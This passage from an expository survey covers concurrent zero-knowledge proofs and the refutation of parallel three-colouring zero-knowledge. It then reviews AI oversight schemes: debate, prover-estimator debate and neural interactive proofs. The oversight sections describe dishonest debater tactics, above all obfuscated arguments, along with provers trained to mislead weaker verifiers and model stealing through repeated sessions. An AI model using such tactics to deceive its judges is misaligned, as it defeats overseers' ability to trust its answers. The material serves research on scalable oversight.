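But the certificates are now an input to the committed program, and their number grows with the number of sessions. If a cheating prover could choose them freely, r would again have to grow with the number of sessions. Chung and colleagues therefore add certificates about certificates. A second-level certificate shows that a committed program generated n first-level ones, so the prover could not choose them freely. A third-level certificate covers n second-level ones, and so on.

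Suppose n = 100 and V\* sends a million messages. There are 1,000,000 first-level certificates, 10,000 at the second level, 100 at the third and one at the fourth. At any moment, each level has fewer than 100 certificates that no higher certificate covers yet, so the prover has free choice over fewer than 400 certificates. The work still multiplies from level to level, but there are only four levels. If each multiplied the work by ten, the total factor would be 10,000, compared with 10^40 for 40 nested sessions without certificates. For any polynomial number of messages, the number of levels is constant.

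This gives a constant-round public-coin argument for NP that is zero-knowledge, with an explicit simulator, in any polynomial number of concurrent sessions. It assumes collision-resistant hash functions and P-certificates that withstand attackers running in slightly more than polynomial time.

The main doubt concerns the certificates, for which the best-known candidate is a one-message proof system that Silvio Micali proposed in the 1990s using Fiat and Shamir's method. Barak's protocol shows that this method can fail. Chung and colleagues reply that the known failures involve protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, whereas Micali's construction is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power if the hash function behaves like a truly random one.

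They also point out that anyone who has broken a P-certificate can demonstrate the break, since an efficient test can run the program and compare its output with the certified one. But without a shared string, Micali's construction is a candidate only against uniform provers, so the protocol has the same limitation.

### Obfuscation and the remaining question

Chung, Lin and Pass replaced this assumption in 2015 with indistinguishability obfuscation that is secure against attackers running for more than polynomial time, according to *Magic Adversaries Versus Individual Reduction* (2017).

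Pandey, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2013), in *Obfuscation-based Non-black-box Simulation and Four Message Concurrent Zero Knowledge for NP*, gave a protocol with only four messages. They assumed differing-input obfuscation, which makes two programs look alike whenever no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ. In the 2015 version, they weakened this to public-coin differing-input obfuscation, which has to make the programs look alike only if finding such an input is hard even for someone who sees the random coins used to choose them. Their simulator is explicit, never rewinds and always runs in polynomial time. Four messages are too few for a black-box simulator that has to handle concurrent sessions.

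| Year | Protocol | Rounds | Sessions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Barak | Constant | Concurrent, number fixed in advance | Collision-resistant hash functions |
| 2011 | Pass and colleagues | Constant | Any polynomial number in parallel | Collision-resistant hash functions |
| 2012 | Gupta and Sahai | Constant | Any polynomial number, concurrent | A knowledge assumption |
| 2013 | Goyal | Polynomial | Any polynomial number, concurrent | Collision-resistant hash functions |
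| 2013 | Canetti, Lin and Paneth | log^(1+ε) n | Any polynomial number, concurrent | Collision-resistant hash functions, one of them shared by everyone |
| 2013 | Chung and colleagues | Constant | Any polynomial number, concurrent | Collision-resistant hash functions and P-certificates |
| 2015 | Chung, Lin and Pass | Constant | Any polynomial number, concurrent | Indistinguishability obfuscation with more than polynomial security |
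| 2015 | Pandey and colleagues | 4 | Any polynomial number, concurrent | Public-coin differing-input obfuscation |

*Magic Adversaries Versus Individual Reduction* describes constant-round concurrent zero-knowledge from standard assumptions as an open problem in 2017. Since then, Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai have built indistinguishability obfuscation from four well-studied assumptions, each required to hold even against subexponential-time attackers. Their construction, combined with the 2015 protocol of Chung, Lin and Pass, appears to give a constant-round protocol without any assumption made specially for obfuscation. The question still seems to be open in 2026 for assumptions that only rule out polynomial-time attackers, such as the collision-resistant hash functions that are enough for Barak's protocol.

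*On the Impossibility of Post-Quantum Black-Box Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds* shows that no constant-round protocol for NP has a black-box simulator for verifiers with quantum computers, even for a single session, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

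## Whether the parallel three-colouring proof is zero-knowledge (1999–2025)

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson could not prove in 1986 that their three-colouring protocol stays zero-knowledge when its copies run in parallel. Nobody settled the question from a standard assumption for more than thirty years. Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem excludes a black-box simulator unless NP is contained in BPP, but this does not rule out zero-knowledge, because the theorem also excludes such a simulator for Barak's protocol, which is zero-knowledge. The parallel version hides which colouring the prover holds, and it leaks nothing to a verifier that picks its edges at random. If it were also zero-knowledge against dishonest verifiers, every problem in NP would have a three-round zero-knowledge proof, provided that one-message commitments exist.

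### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The answer came from a method Fiat and Shamir introduced in 1986 to turn identification schemes into digital signatures. Cryptographers now call it the Fiat–Shamir transform and apply it to public-coin protocols generally. For a three-round proof of a statement x, someone first picks a hash function h at random from a fixed family and publishes it. The prover then sends its opening α, the question β = h(x, α) and its answer γ in one message. The verifier recomputes β and then checks the conversation as usual.

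To sign a document, the signer includes it in the input to the hash function.

A cheating prover no longer has to accept the first question, because it can prepare new boxes and hash again. Suppose a graph with 100 edges has no valid colouring and the prover's boxes contain one faulty edge per copy. With 10,000 copies in parallel, a single hash of all the boxes selects the edge to check in every copy, and the prover needs about 5 × 10^43 attempts to avoid every faulty edge. With 10,000 copies in sequence, the hash function selects one edge at a time. If it selects the faulty edge, the prover can redo that copy's boxes before moving on, so it needs only about 10,100 attempts in total. The transform therefore fails for the sequential version whatever hash function the designer chooses.

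For the parallel version, the transform is provably sound if h behaves like a truly random function. But a real hash function has a short program that a cheating prover might exploit. For some arguments, including Barak's, the transform is unsound with every hash function.

### A verifier that hashes

*Magic Functions* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 1999) connected the soundness of the Fiat–Shamir transform with zero-knowledge. *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) gives a short form of the argument, which starts by assuming that a public-coin proof is zero-knowledge and that some family of hash functions keeps its Fiat–Shamir version sound.

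1. Let V\* be a verifier that receives h as its auxiliary input and answers each of the prover's messages with the hash of the conversation so far. By assumption, V\* has an efficient simulator.
2. To decide whether x is true, pick h at random and run the simulator on x and h. Accept x if the honest verifier would accept the simulated conversation and every question in it is the correct hash.
3. If x is true, a real conversation passes both checks almost every time, so a simulated one must pass them almost as often.
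4. If x is false, a simulated conversation that passes is a forged one-message proof, which soundness almost never allows.

The problem is therefore in BPP. So if a problem is outside BPP and some hash family keeps the transform sound, the protocol is not zero-knowledge. Holmgren and colleagues describe the two conditions as equivalent, though three-colouring needs only this direction.

Reading the verifier's program might let a simulator succeed against Goldreich and Krawczyk's V_h, but it does not help here, because the transform has to be sound against provers who know h. The argument also explains why the transform fails for the sequential protocol. That protocol is zero-knowledge, so no hash function could have made the transformed version sound.

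### Too many questions to avoid

Showing that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge requires a suitable hash function h. Call a list of t questions, one for each copy, bad for an opening message α if a cheating prover who sent α could answer all of them. It must be infeasible, even for someone who knows h, to find an α for which h(α) is a bad list. The function that Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum built in 2017 has this property for every constant-round public-coin proof, but it relies on strong assumptions about obfuscation.

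Holmgren and colleagues assume only that the learning with errors problem is hard. In this problem, someone chooses secret numbers modulo q and publishes many random linear combinations of them, each with a small random error added. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the secret numbers. They assume that no efficient algorithm can even distinguish the published results from random numbers.

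Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian had used this assumption in 2019, building on work by Ran Canetti and others, to construct hash functions that avoid one bad value for each opening α. Let f be an efficient function that computes the bad value from α. The security proof replaces the hash function h with one that secretly computes f(α) and then outputs something else. No efficient attacker can detect the replacement, so none can find an α with h(α) = f(α), since no such α exists after the replacement.

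This is enough for Blum's protocol for graph tours, where a cheating prover's boxes let it answer at most one of the two possible questions in each copy, so at most one list of questions is bad, however many copies there are. In three-colouring, a cheating prover may be able to answer 99 of the 100 possible questions in each copy. With 10,000 copies, there may be 99^10,000 bad lists, a number with 19,957 digits. These are only about 2 in 10^44 of all possible lists, but the replacement function would have to compute every one of them to avoid them.

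### A code that leaves few bad lists

Holmgren and colleagues exploit the product structure of the bad lists. Let S_i be the set of edges that the prover could open successfully in copy i. A list of questions is bad if its first edge is in S_1, its second in S_2, and so on, so the bad lists form the product S_1 × … × S_t. Each S_i can be large but lacks at least one edge.

Their hash function produces a short seed, which a code then expands into a list of t edges. The code has to be list-recoverable, which means that for any sets S_1, …, S_t of limited size, only a polynomial number of seeds lead to bad lists, and an efficient algorithm can find them all.

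Suppose a protocol with the questions 0, 1 and 2 is run in four copies, and a prover can answer two of the three questions in each copy. Of the 81 possible lists of questions, 16 are bad, meaning the prover can answer every question in them. If only the nine lists of the form (a, b, a + b, a + 2b) are allowed, where the seed (a, b) is a pair of numbers from 0 to 2 and the sums are modulo 3, at most two are bad, whichever question the prover cannot answer in each copy. For example, if it cannot answer 1 in the first copy or 0 in the other three, the bad lists are 0112 and 0221. About a fifth of the lists are bad with or without the restriction, but with it a hash function has to avoid two values instead of 16. Holmgren and colleagues need codes that keep the number of bad seeds polynomial while making their proportion negligible.

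Ordinary pseudorandom generators also expand a short seed, but the known ones leave a number of bad seeds exponential in the seed's length. A random code has few enough bad seeds, but its table would need a row for every seed, which is too many to search efficiently. Holmgren and colleagues therefore combine two codes. An algebraic code by Farzad Parvaresh and Alexander Vardy turns the seed into a sequence of symbols, and a small random table turns each symbol into a block of edges. To find the bad seeds, an algorithm first searches the table, block by block, for symbols whose edges all lie in the relevant sets. The decoding algorithm for the algebraic code then finds every seed that fits these symbols.

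The proof also needs a way to compute the sets S_i, which depend on the colours in the prover's boxes. Holmgren and colleagues therefore have the prover commit by encrypting each colour with a public key. Anyone with the matching secret key can decrypt the boxes and see which edges have two different colours. No party in a real session needs this key, but the security proof uses it to make f efficient.

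The security proof can now rely on guessing in advance which bad seed an attacker will hit. With 1,000 bad seeds, the guess is right one time in 1,000, which is often enough to contradict the assumption, but a guess among 99^10,000 possibilities would be right too rarely to do so.

### Which protocols the result covers

The theorem applies to three-round commit-and-open proofs. In these, the prover commits to a string, and the verifier sends a random question that determines which positions the prover opens. The verifier then checks that the openings are valid and otherwise bases its decision only on the revealed values. Holmgren and colleagues know of no general-purpose public-coin zero-knowledge proof for NP outside this class.

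Suppose one copy of such a proof has soundness error 1 − ε, the problem is outside BPP, and learning with errors is hard. If the prover commits with a public-key encryption scheme that always decrypts correctly, then λ/ε parallel copies are not zero-knowledge, where λ is the security parameter. For a graph with 100 edges and λ = 128, that is 12,800 copies. The public key is part of a string that both parties share, which can be random if the encryption scheme is suitable. This choice of commitment is not contrived, since it goes back to the original three-colouring paper, as Holmgren and colleagues point out.

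The theorem does not cover Kilian's succinct argument, which is a commit-and-open protocol. Its commitments are very short hashes of long strings, so no key could recover the contents.

The theorem also leaves a small gap in the number of copies. Under a stronger version of the assumption, it applies when the number of copies is proportional to (log λ)^c/ε, for some constant c greater than 1. Slightly fewer copies might still give a negligible soundness error, and the theorem does not rule out that such a protocol is zero-knowledge. Closing the gap completely would be very hard because, according to an earlier result that Holmgren and colleagues cite, it would show that deciding whether a logical circuit can output 1 takes exponential time.

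The paper's subtitle states flatly that the parallel protocol is not zero-knowledge. Oded Goldreich, in his comments on *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, observes that the old conjecture was vague because it did not specify the commitment scheme. He gives two extreme readings:

- In the maximal reading, the parallel protocol is zero-knowledge with any constant-round commitment scheme.
- In the minimal reading, it is zero-knowledge with at least one constant-round public-coin commitment scheme.

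Goldreich thinks the maximal reading, which one bad scheme is enough to refute, fits the original conjecture best. He also says he never believed the conjecture. He leaves the minimal reading as a challenge. Refuting it would require a suitable hash function for every such scheme, including those without a key that opens the boxes. The 2017 function does this under its obfuscation assumptions, but nobody has done it from learning with errors alone.

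### What the verifier takes away

After a session, V\* has a transcript (α, β, γ) in which β is the hash of x and α, and this transcript is a complete one-message proof of x. V\* could not, in general, have produced it alone, because an efficient algorithm that produced such transcripts for all true statements could replace the simulator in the 1999 argument and put the problem in BPP.

The record can convince other people. Rotem (2025), in *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited*, notes that any public-coin proof can convince an outside observer who trusts the verifier to choose its messages properly. When the verifier uses the hash function h, the observer only needs to trust the choice of h. A prover that used the parallel protocol so that it could later deny having proved anything loses that protection.

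The record need not help anyone find the colouring, and the theorem does not provide an algorithm that recovers one from it.

For Blum's protocol, such a record can even be zero-knowledge if a trusted party supplies the hash function h. The 2019 work used this to build one-message zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. In that setting, the simulator may choose h to fit a conversation it has already prepared, whereas in the interactive protocol V\* supplies h.

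### Longer protocols and proofs of knowledge

Rotem uses the Fiat–Shamir transform to extend Goldreich and Krawczyk's bound on black-box simulators, without assuming that learning with errors is hard. He proves that if a problem has a proof or argument with a black-box simulator, and the Fiat–Shamir version of that protocol is sound when a truly random function replaces the hash function h, then the problem is in BPP.

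As in the original proof, a simulator that succeeds on false statements can be turned into a cheating prover. Goldreich and Krawczyk's cheating prover interacts with a live verifier and has to guess which of the simulator's messages to forward, so their bound holds only for a constant number of rounds. Rotem's cheating prover attacks the Fiat–Shamir version and doesn't have to guess, because it can pass all of the simulator's messages to the random function.

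The result therefore covers protocols whose number of rounds grows with the length of the statement, as long as they are round-by-round sound. In such a protocol, a prover trying to prove a false statement starts in a losing position, and each random message from the verifier has only a negligible chance of getting the prover out of it. Any public-coin proof becomes round-by-round sound if enough copies run in parallel. Pass, Tseng and Wikström had already ruled out black-box simulators for parallel copies of public-coin proofs, but Rotem's theorem also applies to protocols that are round-by-round sound without repetition.

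He also treats proofs of knowledge, which the original bound does not cover when the statement is easy to check. The main example is Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of the exponent w for which g^w = x. Every x in the groups it uses has such an exponent, so checking that one exists is trivial, but finding it is hard.

1. The prover picks a random r and sends R = g^r.
2. The verifier sends a random number c.
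3. The prover sends z = c·w + r, and the verifier checks that g^z = x^c·R.

In the earlier example with p = 23, g = 5, x = 8 and w = 6, the prover might pick r = 3 and send R = 10. If c = 2, the prover answers z = 15, and both 5¹⁵ and 8² × 10 leave remainder 19 when divided by 23.

When c can take only a few values, a simulator can guess it. Rotem shows that the usual version, where c comes from a huge range, has no black-box simulator unless discrete logarithms in the group are easy to compute. A black-box simulator could act as a prover in the Fiat–Shamir version, and that version's extractor would then obtain w from it without anyone having supplied w.

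Rotem also excludes simulators that work in every group without using how the group's elements are represented. A simulator for Schnorr's protocol would therefore have to use both the verifier's program and the representation of the group's elements, which he considers unlikely.

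## Debate and prover–verifier protocols for overseeing AI (2018–2026)

The verifier in Schnorr's protocol can check the prover's answer with a short calculation. People who train AI systems often have no such quick check. If a model drafts a long legal contract, an expert has to read all of it to tell whether it is sound, and training requires many such judgments. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising work that is too long or too hard to check directly. Since 2018, some have tried to solve it with ideas from interactive proofs, treating the AI system as a powerful, untrusted prover and a person or weaker model as the verifier, or judge.

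### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game. Both systems get the same question and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks an answer directly can settle only questions in NP. Suppose debater A claims that a computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, ends in 1, and debater B disagrees.

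1. A states what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint.
2. B says which half contains an error.
3. They repeat this for the half that B chose.

After 40 halvings, one step is left, and the judge checks it. If A's claim is false, at least one half contains an error at each halving, so an honest B can always choose a half with an error. If the claim is true, an honest A gives the correct midpoints, and B's challenges end at a correct step.

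Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The judge lacked information that the debaters had, so the result is weak evidence about questions where the judge can see everything but cannot follow the reasoning.

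### Debaters with limited computing power

To state what a trillion-step computation looks like at its midpoint, a debater has to know it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

They model human judgement as an oracle, which a computation can consult but not inspect. This rules out the standard proofs with one prover. Those can also decide every problem in PSPACE, but only if the verifier has the program of the computation, and nobody has a program for human judgement. With two competing provers, a very simple protocol works:

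1. A writes out every step of its work, including its predictions of what a human would say.
2. B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and no other, asking a human at most once.

People do not always agree, so in a second version A predicts probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it puts the chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it at 3/4. If B objects, human raters look at the study. A wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw, and B wins otherwise. If B does not object, the debaters toss a coin together to choose the answer for this step, so that neither controls it.

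Small errors in many predictions could still add up. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore assume that if every prediction is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ, for some number K. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task. It is nevertheless large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. (A version that they checked with the Lean proof assistant uses other constants.)

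*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how much of a debate the judge has to read, this time with debaters that have unlimited computing power and a judge that tosses no coins. In a debate about a logical circuit with a million gates, A writes down the output of every gate, and B gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads this number, which takes 20 bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

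"Debate is efficient with your time" proves that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which the judge has to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least around 20 bits if the problem depends on the whole input. The paper gives 20 as the number needed however hard the problem, but its upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate, and is 43 bits for a circuit with 10^12 gates. Letting the judge toss coins can save only about three bits.

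### Obfuscated arguments

The doubly-efficient protocol requires A to write out its whole argument in steps that a human could check. But an AI system may reach its answer by a shortcut whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same model, discusses this case and considers an obvious remedy, expanding only the disputed part.

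Suppose debater A's argument has 10,000 top-level steps, and justifying each one takes 10,000 human-checkable steps, for 100 million in total. If A writes only the top-level steps, debater B picks one, and A expands it, A writes only 20,000 steps. This works if B knows which step is wrong. If exactly one top-level step is false and neither debater can tell which, B picks it with probability 1/10,000.

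In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that such arguments come up in practice. They had tested debate with human judges and human debaters, mostly on physics problems. New rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and shifting the meaning of a claim, but not with this one. A dishonest debater could do the following:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
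2. Make sure that the subclaim, if false, would help to support the wrong answer.
3. Argue for it, and repeat with further subclaims.

The debater has a long argument that contains a few false steps but does not know where they are. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a correct long argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

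Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one claim must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They found no such way to tell good arguments from bad ones in the physics debates.

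The PSPACE result depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with an argument short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In an obfuscated argument, B loses because it has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, that gives this task to the other side. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge, and Alice's reward depends on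 how far off Bob was.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being it. Whichever Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from confusion that she cannot resolve herself.

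The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten risks of 1% can add up to 10%. If the claim is that most of 99 papers support a finding, and 66 do, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 66/17, or about 3.9.

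An honest Alice wins against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. Against a dishonest Alice, some Bob wins on average over the questions, even if her argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe the effort Bob needs as comparable to Alice's. However, their bound on it contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. For honesty to score noticeably better than lying, the bound must also grow with the square of ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that square is about 2 × 10^13. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for shallow arguments with few subclaims at each level. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who found and corrected the error became co-authors.

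*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later protocol that covers the same arguments without any estimates. Alice also states her answer to every subclaim, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support the finding, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so she loses at once. If she claims 66, Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

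Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, so about 300 debates would expose it more than 99% of the time, even though the complete argument could contain 99³ = 970,299 claims at the lowest level. The guarantee holds for every question and any strategy Alice uses, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do much better, because any such protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d.

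### A single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They return to a single prover and a verifier that can ask a human or query a database. No such protocol can work for every computation. For example, if the result depends on each of 10,000 human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers changes. If the fraction is 1%, a prover has to falsify more than 100 of the 10,000 answers to change the result, and a verifier that checks 500 at random misses all of them less than 1% of the time. The prover might also falsify the questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to send short checksums of all the questions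 and answers at the start, and later prove that the questions and answers are consistent with each other.

One version is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Another needs a constant number of rounds but is sound only against polynomial-time provers. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs to query it only once. That could suit a database better than human judgement, because a standard method can convert a database into such a polynomial.

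### Verifiers that learn to ask questions

In the protocols described so far, a designer writes the rules of the conversation. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which two neural networks learn what to say to each other. The prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the best strategies in this format need not form a valid proof. They let the verifier ask questions over several rounds instead.

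Let W₁ be the verifier's worst error rate on true statements and W₀ its worst error rate on false ones. The verifier learns to minimise W₁ + W₀. The prover learns to minimise W₁ − W₀, so it does best when the verifier accepts every statement, true or false. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can.

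Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols. Five have one verifier: Anil's game, debate, a game with one helpful and one misleading prover, and their own protocols with one prover or two cooperating ones. None of these five is zero-knowledge. The other two are zero-knowledge, and they add two networks to the verifier's side. One is a dishonest verifier that tries to draw out information, and the other is a simulator that gets the statement and the right answer but never talks to the prover. Training measures the gap between real and simulated conversations as in the definition of statistical zero-knowledge, using the statement where the gap is largest. The dishonest verifier is trained to widen the gap, and the prover and the simulator are trained to narrow it. Hammond and Adam-Day list the one-prover zero-knowledge protocol as covering PSPACE, but their theorem applies only to problems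 that have a statistically zero-knowledge proof, which NP-complete problems very probably lack.

Their first experiment used 10,000 synthetic pairs of graphs with about ten vertices each, and the verifier had to decide whether the two graphs in a pair were isomorphic. With one prover, the verifier learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. It could pick a random vertex in one graph and ask for its match in the other. Debate, Anil's game and the version with two cooperating provers did no better. In the zero-knowledge protocol, a larger penalty for leaking tended to reduce the gap between real and simulated conversations.

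The second experiment was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The protocols with one prover or two cooperating provers raised accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because a later change to the training method made the verifier trained alone much more accurate.

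Debate between language models has also brought modest gains. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than with no help. Arnesen and colleagues found the same year that training the debaters made the judge more accurate.

### One session of each scheme

| Scheme | Provers | Relation between provers | Soundness holds against | Are the judge's coins public? | Is secrecy from the judge a goal? |
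|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | 2 | Compete | Unbounded provers, if the honest one is unbounded too | The judge needs none | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2 | Compete | Unbounded provers | The judge needs none until the debate ends | No |
| Prover–estimator debate | 2 | Compete | Bounded provers, on average over questions | Yes, tossed after each estimate | No |
| Debate with a sensitivity check | 2 | Compete | Unbounded provers | The judge needs none; Bob's random choices are public | No |
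| Single prover, robust computation | 1 | – | Unbounded provers in one version, bounded in another | The verifier announces its random checks late | No |
| Prover–verifier game (2021) | 1 | – | The kinds of prover that the game allows | The verifier asks nothing | No |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 or 2 | Cooperate | Any prover in theory; in practice, provers like those in training | Not necessarily | No |
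| Zero-knowledge neural proof | 1 or 2 | Cooperate | The same | Not necessarily | Yes |

### When secrecy matters

Secrecy would defeat the purpose of most oversight. Barnes and Christiano want a method that lets people learn anything the model knows, and a debater that withholds useful information should lose.

Secrecy matters when the judge is an outsider whom the developer does not trust with the model. Hammond and Adam-Day mention model stealing, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. A developer may also have to prove something about a model it wants to keep secret. For example, a regulator might require a model to refuse at least 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The developer could commit to the model's parameters and prove in zero-knowledge that the committed model passes. The parameters are the witness, so the statement is in NP and the protocols for three-colouring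 apply in principle. The regulator would learn that the model passes, but nothing about the parameters or the individual answers.

This works only if a program can score the test. If people have to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal, they have to see the answer, so the proof can no longer hide it.

A neural proof trained for secrecy offers weaker protection than a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof. Cryptographic zero-knowledge requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, whereas training shows only that one network failed to extract much from the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods lack the strength of cryptographic proofs, and that the training rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, a skill it might later use on people.

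## Running many oversight sessions at once (2020–2026)

Developers who train models by debate run a very large number of sessions, many at the same time. They may also run several on one question to get a more reliable verdict. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already relied on a debate-like protocol, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But the guarantees for debate and prover–verifier games apply to a single session, and no paper seems to directly address what happens to them when many sessions run together.

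Some cryptographic theorems apply to certain oversight schemes because those schemes meet the theorems' conditions. In other cases there is only an analogy with a known attack. Researchers have measured the errors that AI judges share.

### Secrecy

Debate does not guarantee secrecy, so it is unaffected when zero-knowledge fails in parallel or concurrent sessions. If a judge learns more from two debates than from one, the judge is better informed and no guarantee is broken.

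The theorems apply unchanged to a developer who uses a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model passes a test. If 30 regulators check the model at once over the internet, the developer needs a protocol that stays zero-knowledge in concurrent sessions.

Hammond and Adam-Day's two zero-knowledge protocols for neural networks also have a secrecy guarantee. Their definition is the statistical one, except that real and simulated messages may differ by up to ε. With ε = 0.01, no test can distinguish real sessions from simulated ones with an advantage above 0.01. Every verifier in a class V must have a simulator, also in V, that receives only the problem instance. But neither the verifier nor the simulator receives an auxiliary input. The 1985 definition also lacked this input, which let the password protocol leak a secret in the second session.

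That counterexample does not apply here, because the password protocol is zero-knowledge only against efficient tests, while this definition bounds the difference for every test. For repeated sessions on one statement, Birrell and Vadhan's argument therefore seems to carry over, even to provers with unlimited computing power. In that argument, a new verifier simulates the first session privately and takes part only in the second. Each session adds at most ε to the difference, so after k sessions it is at most kε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 after 20 sessions and reaches 1 after 100, where it guarantees nothing.

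This is an inference, not a published theorem. It requires that verifiers may announce their private information at the end of a session, because the definition compares only messages, not the verifier's coin tosses. It also requires that V contain a verifier with a simulator inside it. The class of efficient algorithms meets this second requirement, because combining efficient algorithms gives another efficient algorithm. A class of networks with a maximum size may not, because a network made of two maximum-size networks is too large for the class.

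Nothing follows from this about sessions on different statements, or about a verifier that has read the records of other people's sessions. Goldreich and Oren's remedy would be to give the verifier and the simulator the same auxiliary string. In training, a developer could do this by giving both networks the record of earlier sessions, but in Hammond and Adam-Day's game they receive only the instance and its correct answer.

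A protocol that is zero-knowledge in one session may not be zero-knowledge when sessions run in parallel. Feige and Shamir's discrete-logarithm protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge in one session but reveals the whole witness in two parallel ones. The minimum numbers of rounds for black-box simulation do not settle whether parallel sessions stay zero-knowledge in the training game, because that game lets the simulator adapt to one particular verifier.

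The definition also lets the protocol leak the prover's answers, though not how the prover reaches them. In training, the simulator receives the correct answer along with the instance, so the protocol may reveal one answer per session. Someone who wants to steal the model can therefore run a million sessions on different inputs and train a copy on the answers.

### Many questions, one verdict each

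Suppose a developer runs 1,000 sessions, each on a different question and each with a 1% chance of ending in a wrong verdict. The developer should expect about 10 wrong verdicts whether or not the errors are independent, but the spread around that average depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, the number is usually between 4 and 16, and the chance of no error at all is about one in 23,000. If they always coincide, all 1,000 verdicts are right 99% of the time and all are wrong 1% of the time.

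The calculation assumes that each session's error stays at 1% while the others are running. This holds for a single prover and a verifier with no long-term secret. In a debate, honest debaters' messages in other sessions may help a dishonest debater, so an error rate from isolated sessions may be too low.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over questions, so all ten wrong verdicts could also concern the same dangerous subject. In cryptography, by contrast, soundness holds for every false statement, no matter who chooses it.

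### One question, many verdicts

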